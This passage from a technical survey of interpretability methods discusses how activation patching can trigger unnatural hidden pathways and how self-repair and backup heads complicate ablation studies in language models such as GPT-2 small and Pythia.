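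Gupta and colleagues used two tests to check how realistic their InterpBench models were. For one task they examined closely, the model's weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than those of a compiled one. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured how accuracy changed as they made ACDC stricter. The InterpBench models again resembled ordinary networks more than the compiled models did.

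These checks provide little evidence about whether the computation is organised as it would be in an ordinary network. Models trained without the third penalty, in which components outside the circuit still affect the answer, scored slightly higher on the ACDC comparison. A network can therefore look realistic on this test whether or not its computation stays inside the intended circuit.

Circuits should also be easier to find in these models than in language models. Each model is very small and performs one task, whereas a component in a language model may serve many tasks. Training also assigns each step of the algorithm to whole heads or layers, while an ordinary network can spread a variable across directions that mix several units.

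Gupta and colleagues therefore present InterpBench as a minimum standard. They argue that a method that cannot find these circuits will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art models. EAP may be an exception if it failed because the gradients were unusually small. Success on InterpBench is an even less reliable guide to performance in other models than failure is. In Geng and colleagues' search results, faithfulness under resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs in the pretrained models, compared with 8.7% in InterpBench. They do not attribute the gap to model size or artificial training alone, because the tasks, the candidates and the number of ties also differed.

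More realistic benchmarks could build several circuits into each model, or assign variables to directions instead of whole heads, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. Looser training would probably also produce more natural networks, but it would leave more ways to solve the task without the intended circuit.

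## Interventions that trigger computation the model does not normally use

An intervention can create an activation that no ordinary input would produce, and later layers may respond with computation they never otherwise perform. The output can then change exactly as an explanation predicts, even though the model normally works differently.

### How patching creates unnatural activations

The natural distribution is the range of activations a network produces on ordinary inputs. Both activations used in a patch come from this range, but a mixture of the two may fall outside it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge.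 Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

A general proof shows that patching coordinates is certain to keep activations within the natural range only if every combination of individually possible coordinate values occurs naturally. Otherwise, some patch will produce an unnatural activation.

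Grant and colleagues then measured three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features. Researchers put the reconstructed activation back into the model.
- The version of DAS in this test also learns how many directions to swap.

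The earth mover's distance is the average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three intervention methods, the distance between the resulting activations and natural ones was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This does not show that the conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether a divergence from the natural distribution matters depends on how the rest of the network responds. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that the explanation describes. For example, adding a vector v from the nullspace of a weight matrix W doesn't change the matrix's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. A divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a variable. Changing the variable from 2 to 5 might create a combination of values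 that never occurs naturally, but the output would stay the same.

A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that answers "class A" when the total output of three units is positive. The third unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero if the result is negative:

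| Natural activation | Class | Third unit's sum | Third unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | −2 | 0 |

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the answer changes to A entirely because of a unit that no natural input activates. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also changes the answer, but through a unit that the first class A input activates. The same intervention can therefore change the answer through different units on different inputs.

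A hidden pathway can also have effects that an experiment does not reveal. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.8 does not change the answer on natural inputs, but after the patch it changes the answer to a third class. A researcher who tested the patch only without that signal would miss this effect.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from activating a hidden pathway depends on the claim being tested. It may be acceptable if the claim is only that a vector can steer the model's answer, but it is a problem if the claim is that the model normally uses that vector.

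### A patch that works through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Their toy network copies its input x to the output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h2 + h3 = x

The output does not depend on h1. h2 is always 0, although it would affect the output if it had another value. Only h3 carries x to the output.

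Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their positions along the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Moving the second state by that amount adds (2, 2, 0), which gives h = (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

A researcher would expect this result if the direction stored x. But h3 still has the value 1, and the output changes because of h2, which is normally 0. The difference in h1 determines how far the patch moves the state along the diagonal, and this movement changes h2 as well. Copying h1 and h2 in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

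Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers mainly encodes whether the name to avoid is the first or the second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

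To check for an illusion, they removed the part of each direction that later computation ignores and patched along what remained. For the MLP, the ignored part is the nullspace of its output matrix, which takes up at least three quarters of the activation space. No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so there they removed whatever the three Name Movers ignore when deciding where to attend. The results on new names, objects and sentence templates were:

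| Patched activation | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the other name on average. When the part of each direction that cannot influence the output by itself was removed, the residual stream direction kept most of its effect, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's original preference.

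Alternatively, the MLP may contain two directions that both carry name order but normally cancel out, and the patch may disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They also argue that almost exact cancellation between strong signals is probably rare. Finally, they predict on theoretical grounds that a similar direction exists in almost every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

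### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test can reject a correct explanation. They applied it to h3 in the toy network, which does carry x. Part of the h3 direction lies in the nullspace. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5.

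But this calculation uses a shortened vector, whereas the original test rescales the remaining part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues expected this to make the problem worse, but rescaling gives h = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector along the same line. Without rescaling, both directions fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network. The MLP in GPT-2 small is less restrictive, because its output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

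Wu and colleagues also argue more broadly that differences between natural inputs usually include some variation that the next layer ignores, so a direction that captures a variable well may include some of that variation too. They regard this as a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. They add that the toy network can be rewritten in rotated coordinates, so that it computes x − x + x and the misleading direction becomes an ordinary unit that stores x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a similar rewriting of a transformer would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, and that these have different functions.

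The two groups also disagree about the evidence from language models. The intervention changed 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything, since DAS often reaches about 85% in their own work. They point out that a large relative fall in the logit difference can be trivial. A drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing half the logit difference is substantial for a single component, because three such components together could change the answer.

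A second experiment found directions in GPT-2 XL that change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was learned from one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. This is a serious weakness, because a direction fitted to one pair may only insert the other answer.

Both groups agreed on where GPT-2 small represents name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS changed about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP. The two groups still disagreed about whether a successful patch through a normally inactive pathway is an illusion or a discovery about the network, and about how often such patches occur in practice.

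*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with patches that replace the whole activation at the same site. Patching the MLP direction weakens the model's preference, but replacing the whole MLP activation does not, so by this standard the direction has an effect that the network does not produce. However, the residual stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so a larger effect alone does not show that a direction is misleading. The paper also notes that patching one direction never moves an activation farther than replacing all of it. In the toy network, the misleading patch moves the state by 2.8, while the two natural states are 5.7 apart. A hidden pathway can therefore become active even when the size of the change looks normal.

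### Planting pathways to get exact labels

Researchers have nevertheless used distance from natural activations to check their interventions. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library that flags an activation if it is too far from the natural average, relative to the natural spread. The library labels the flagged patch pernicious if it has a large effect and harmless if it has a small one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two token positions in Google's Gemma 3. Interventions moved the activations by similar amounts at both positions but had much larger effects at one. This is good evidence against general disruption of the model, but it does not rule out a hidden pathway that only one position can activate.

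In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on hidden pathways, so it is hard to tell whether checks for them work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

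The procedure was:

1. Choose a direction in the input to an MLP after the site of the intervention, and record the highest value along it on any benchmark prompt.
2. Add a unit that outputs zero until the value exceeds that maximum by a small margin, and connect the unit to the model's answer.
3. Check that the model still gives the same answer to every benchmark prompt.
4. Run an intervention, then repeat it with the planted units switched off.

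An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the predicted answer only while the planted units are on. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 combinations of model, task and other settings. They used this test to label most of the interventions, and the rest were on unmodified models.

Each modified model had 24 planted units. Half responded to directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention could activate them by moving too far along one of those directions. The other half responded to directions with very little natural variation.

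Liu and Chen made four versions of the pathways. The first used new units that were silent on every benchmark prompt, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third drove 64 existing neurons. In all three, individual units could leave their natural range, so a test that examines one unit at a time could detect these pathways. The fourth, "in-range" version drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

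### Distance fails as a warning sign

Liu and Chen then tested whether distance could separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one (0.5 is chance).

One measure was the distance to the nearest natural activation. Another, which Grant and colleagues had also used, was the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. On the gender task, both measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the verb task, neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62.

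Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance from natural activations worked better when they included failed interventions and tried to detect any case in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference. Distance to the nearest natural activation then had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.84. But researchers usually draw conclusions from successful interventions, where distance was least useful.

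A more elaborate check from Grant and colleagues isolates the unnatural part of an activation, adds it to natural activations and measures how much the output changes. Its performance was inconsistent, with an AUROC ranging from 0.23 to 0.87 depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen proposed a test that looks at what happens after the intervention. It does not require knowing where a hidden pathway is:

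1. On ordinary prompts with the same answer as the intervened run, record the range of each neuron in the later MLP layers, leaving out the most extreme 0.2% of values.
2. Repeat the intervention, but hold every one of these neurons within its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears.

They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution, or HPC:

HPC = logit difference lost by clamping / typical logit difference on ordinary prompts

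Suppose the typical logit difference is 4, and an intervention produces a difference of 5 in favour of the new answer. If clamping lowers this to 1, the HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the unnatural part of the activation has no effect on later neurons, clamping changes nothing and the HPC is 0.

A second version first replaces each layer's activation with the closest match on a surface fitted to 30 similar natural activations, and then applies the clamps. This projection can detect an unnatural combination even when every neuron is within its own range. The AUROCs on the gender task were:

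| Model | Distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Clamping also worked well for visible pathways on the verb task, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 1.00. This is partly by design, because a new unit that is inactive on ordinary prompts has a natural range of zero. Clamping therefore switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels. For this reason, Liu and Chen treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the more informative test.

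On the verb task, clamping detected in-range pathways well in GPT-2 small (0.94) but poorly in the three larger models (0.63–0.65). Adding the projection raised the larger models' scores to 0.75–0.85. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, none of the tests reliably detected in-range pathways.

Individual results can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations.

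### Why optimised interventions find hidden pathways

The DAS objective does not favour the model's usual mechanism, so training can find a pathway the model does not normally use if that pathway makes the answer easier to change.

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained the planted pathways. On the gender task, visible pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference in 81% to 100% of successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway. In-range pathways, which were harder to exploit, did so in only 6% to 25% of successes.

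Results varied more on the verb task. In GPT-2 small, where the natural signal for singular and plural is strong, visible pathways dominated in at most 7% of DAS successes. The share was 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

They also tested a restricted form of DAS that could use neither the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model nor the 32 principal components, the directions along which natural activations vary most. With visible pathways present, it still changed 12–26% of answers on the gender task in GPT-2 small, and the planted pathways accounted for most of the effect in every success. A researcher who did not know about the pathways might have concluded that the model stored gender in the remaining directions.

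One remedy is to add a training penalty that keeps the patched activation close to natural activations with the same values of the proposed variables. When Grant and colleagues tried this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence and may not eliminate hidden pathways. The results on distance also show that a patched activation can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway.

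Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activations in the later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, this lowered the success rate of ordinary DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. DAS could therefore use the model's own mechanism, but rarely did so without the penalty. For restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of those that remained still depended mainly on the visible pathways. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on the larger models.

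### Unmodified models and what clamping misses

The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in ordinary models. To look for natural cases, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted successes with an HPC above 1, where clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference.

For full patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models were above this cutoff, and none in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS could not use the top principal component or the direction that ordinary DAS had found, but it still changed 24–33% of answers on average, depending on the task, and none of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

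In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on the verb task (32%) were above the cutoff with one principal component excluded, and 47 of 155 (30%) were with four excluded. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%. All these cases came from interventions at the final token, where full patching and mean-difference patching produced none. The neurons involved are often active on ordinary prompts, but the intervention had pushed them outside their usual range.

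Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model provides no exact labels. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity if later layers compensate for the change.

A low count does not rule out hidden pathways either. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The results from unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons outside their natural range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of neurons that each stay within it.

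The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token position, so it can miss pathways through attention heads or at other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second MLP layer after the intervention.

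## Components that compensate when another is removed

Later components can compensate for an ablation and hide its effect, which researchers call self-repair. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for example, backup heads compensate when the Name Mover heads are ablated.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the response in GPT-2 small by setting the outputs of the three Name Movers to zero. They tracked each head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit difference without passing through later components:

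| Direct effect of | Intact model | Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The Name Movers' contribution of 2.52 disappeared, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads added 1.11 more than before, and the other heads added 1.16 more. Part of the other heads' increase probably comes from the Negative Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues found to be weaker once the Name Movers are gone.

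Ablating the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30. Ablating them together with the Name Movers lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects. Ablating either group alone therefore misses most of their combined effect, as with the inputs to an OR gate.

### The Hydra effect in whole layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

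An ablation removes a layer's direct effect and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected it to lower the logit by at least the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, it lowered the logit by less. To find out why, they calculated:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The compensation had two sources. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that added 2 to the logit would then lower it by only about 0.6.

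Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

### Self-repair of single heads on general text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one attention head at a time on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They used resample ablation with unrelated text and calculated:

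self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head removes this contribution but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

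Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, with 0.5 of it from the head, and removing the head amplifies the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

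Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair instead.

Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in the final MLP layer, but different ones mattered on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

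Rushing and Nanda also speculated that self-repair exists because many layers each correct whatever error remains in the current prediction. If the head that usually does a task is missing, the signal that the task needs doing stays in the residual stream, where a later head can respond to it. The backup heads in the IOI circuit support this idea, since they start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for induction heads or previous-token heads.

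### Why a small ablation effect is ambiguous

Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.05. The head may contribute only 0.05, or it may contribute 1.0 while later components restore 0.95 after its removal. Measuring the head's direct effect on the output can distinguish these cases, but not for heads that act only through later components, such as the Induction Heads in the IOI circuit.

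Even with both measurements, whether a head counts as important depends on the definition of importance. Suppose a head has a large direct effect, but later components fully compensate when it is removed. The head is unnecessary for the behaviour, but it still supplies the signal when the model runs normally, so an explanation of the intact model should include it.

Rushing and Nanda think repair poses a limited danger to circuit discovery, because it is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. A component near the cutoff could still be wrongly included or excluded.

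The backups themselves are even harder to find, since they may do very little until something else fails. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example:

output = q + (1 − q)b

Suppose q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and a backup component has activation b = 1. When q = 1, changing b does not affect the output, so the gradient for b is zero. A useless component with the same activation would give identical measurements. When q = 0, however, the output equals b, so it depends entirely on the backup. Therefore, a score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from a useless component.

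### Re-scoring heads after removing the main ones

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures every head twice:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and record the change in the logits of all possible next tokens.
2. Ablate the main heads together, here the three Name Movers, and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. With the main heads still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
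4. Score each candidate by how much larger its effect is in step 3 than in step 1.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. Subtracting the effect in one condition from the effect in the other means that a head equally important in both should score zero.

They ranked the 141 heads other than the Name Movers and measured how well each ranking separated the backups from the rest, using AUROC (AUC for short):

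| Ranking by | AUC for the eight known backups |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect after removing the Name Movers | 0.76 |
| Increase in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

These results use zero ablation. With mean ablation, the ordinary ranking does better and the gain is smaller, from 0.75 to 0.97. Even with an AUC of 0.94, only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

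Several controls support the result. Removing any three influential heads might have exposed the same backups, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the Name Movers gave an average AUC of only about 0.40 on new prompts. Preventing the normalisation step from rescaling the residual stream raised the method's AUC to 0.98, so normalisation does not explain its success.

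The comparison could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had characterised the backups by knocking out the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list, without removing anything, of five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but have small direct effects in the intact model. Three of the five were known backups. Conditional co-ablation found the heads on this list with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for ordinary ablation.

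One test of whether the selected heads compensate for the Name Movers was to ablate the Name Movers while holding the top eight selected heads at their intact outputs, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the known backups were held and 0.27 for random heads. However, it fell by 1.97 when the heads held were chosen because they tend to be active together with the Name Movers. The size of the fall therefore shows that a set of heads matters, but not that it is the best list of backups.

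Choosing heads by this shared activity also found the known backups in this circuit with an AUC of 0.93, without removing the Name Movers or any other component. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns measurements of one component at a time, because the score compares heads with each other.

Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 combinations of prompt type and ablated heads, the scores correlated only weakly with repair measured by holding heads fixed (average rank correlation 0.12). Gong and colleagues also removed four induction heads in each of eight other language models, along with ten more heads chosen by various methods. Removing heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused more damage than removing random heads in every model, but removing those chosen by one gradient-based ranking from the intact model caused slightly more damage on average. Conditional co-ablation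 also requires the researcher to know the main heads in advance.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose instead that the components that appear to compensate were active all along. They had four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict, and called them the core.

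Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, a value that favours neither answer. Ahmad and colleagues describe any replacement value v by its dose, λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original. For the true statement, Δ = 2 − 6 = −4. Keeping the activation at 6 gives a dose of λ = 1. Changing it to 5 halves the signal (λ = 0.5), changing it to 4 removes the signal (λ = 0), and changing it to 2 reverses the signal (λ = −1).

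They then measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. In the partner's run, they also set the core to the same dose, relative to that statement's own activation. The contribution, E, roughly followed a straight line:

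E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the part that does. A component with a negative γ, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, opposes the core's signal. A component with a positive γ passes the signal on. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40:

| Dose | Core's signal | Neuron's contribution to the right verdict |
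|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.79 |
| +0.5 | Halved | −0.59 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.39 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.01 |

Removing the core's signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. The neuron was already pushing against the correct verdict and now pushes against it less, so the increase only looks like compensation.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions in the four models and report that 68 follow the law, including 52 that are counterweights. Most of the 81 were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of attention heads or MLP layers. However, a direction counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, which shows that it responds to the core but not that the response is a straight line.

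The better evidence for a line comes from doses that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²), depending on the model. A curve predicted the same points more accurately, as they acknowledge, so the line is an approximation. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

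The model's weights also support the idea that the connection exists before any ablation. The better a direction's input weights matched the core's output, the larger its γ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match predicted the direction's overall effect in the intact model about equally well, so these correlations are not separate evidence about γ.

A component with a negative γ can still support the right verdict. One attention direction in Mistral-7B supports it whether or not the core is intact, but its contribution rises from about +0.22 to +0.30 when the core's signal is removed.

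### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single mechanism that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. It explains some of what Rushing and Nanda observed. The neurons that subtract part of a head's contribution would be counterweights. Replacing a head's output with a random one would disturb the model by a different amount each time, which could account for some of the variation between tokens.

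Gong and colleagues' results on IOI also fit a gradual response. When they reduced the Name Movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the average size of the backups' outputs rose by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. If the backups switched on only after the Name Movers failed, the increases would not be so even. However, these figures are averages over eight heads, which could hide switches in individual heads.

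When Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to IOI, they used two of the Name Movers as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was Negative Name Mover 10.7, with a γ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. The results for the backups were less clear. Head 10.6 had no reliable slope, although Gong and colleagues had seen its direct effect rise from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed all three Name Movers. With another choice of reference run, all ten heads had reliable slopes, so the classification of the weaker heads depends on that choice.

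The dose account also leaves out some forms of self-repair. It does not describe a component that is inactive until an ablation activates it, like the backup in Gong and colleagues' proof, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such components. The account does not replace the explanation based on normalisation either. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they swapped one activation for another, which need not shrink the residual stream as deleting a component does.

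Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments cover one task, and they read the verdict from a single token. They chose directions whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. Their results are good evidence that ablation can expose opposition that was already there, but they do not establish that this explains self-repair in general.

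### What zero, mean and resample ablation would measure

If the dose account is right, the usual types of ablation remove different amounts of the signal. The table uses the example above, in which the core's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and assumes an average of 4.5 over the whole dataset:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
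|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 4.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resample from another true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from another false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation exactly removes the signal only if the midpoint is zero. Here it more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Both changes are outside the range where the line fits.

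Mean ablation comes close to removing the signal when the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements. It can still be far off on individual pairs, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations, which can be small. If the activations were 4.2 and 3.8, the same mean of 4.5 would give a dose of +2.5 on the true statement. The most extreme mean-ablation dose Ahmad and colleagues found had a magnitude of 5.1. In the IOI circuit, mean ablation gave doses outside −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for Name Mover 9.6, but on only 8% for Name Mover 9.9.

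The effect of resample ablation depends on where the replacement activations come from. When they come from statements in the same task, the signal stays roughly unchanged about half the time and reverses the other half. Averaged over runs, the effect is close to removing the signal, even though few individual runs remove it. When the replacements come from unrelated text, the strength of the intervention depends on the core's usual activation on such text. If that activation is near zero, the result resembles zero ablation with added noise.

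For any fixed replacement value, the doses on the two statements in a pair are equal and opposite, so averaging over both statements would cancel these differences if every response were exactly linear. A study that uses only true statements, or whose doses go beyond the linear range, cannot rely on this cancellation.

Applying the law to ordinary ablations also requires an extra assumption. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the law by giving the core the same dose on both statements, which means moving its activation in opposite directions. Zero and mean ablation instead insert the same value for both statements. Ahmad and colleagues present their extension of the law to such designs as a conjecture.

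## One published circuit scored with different ablation settings

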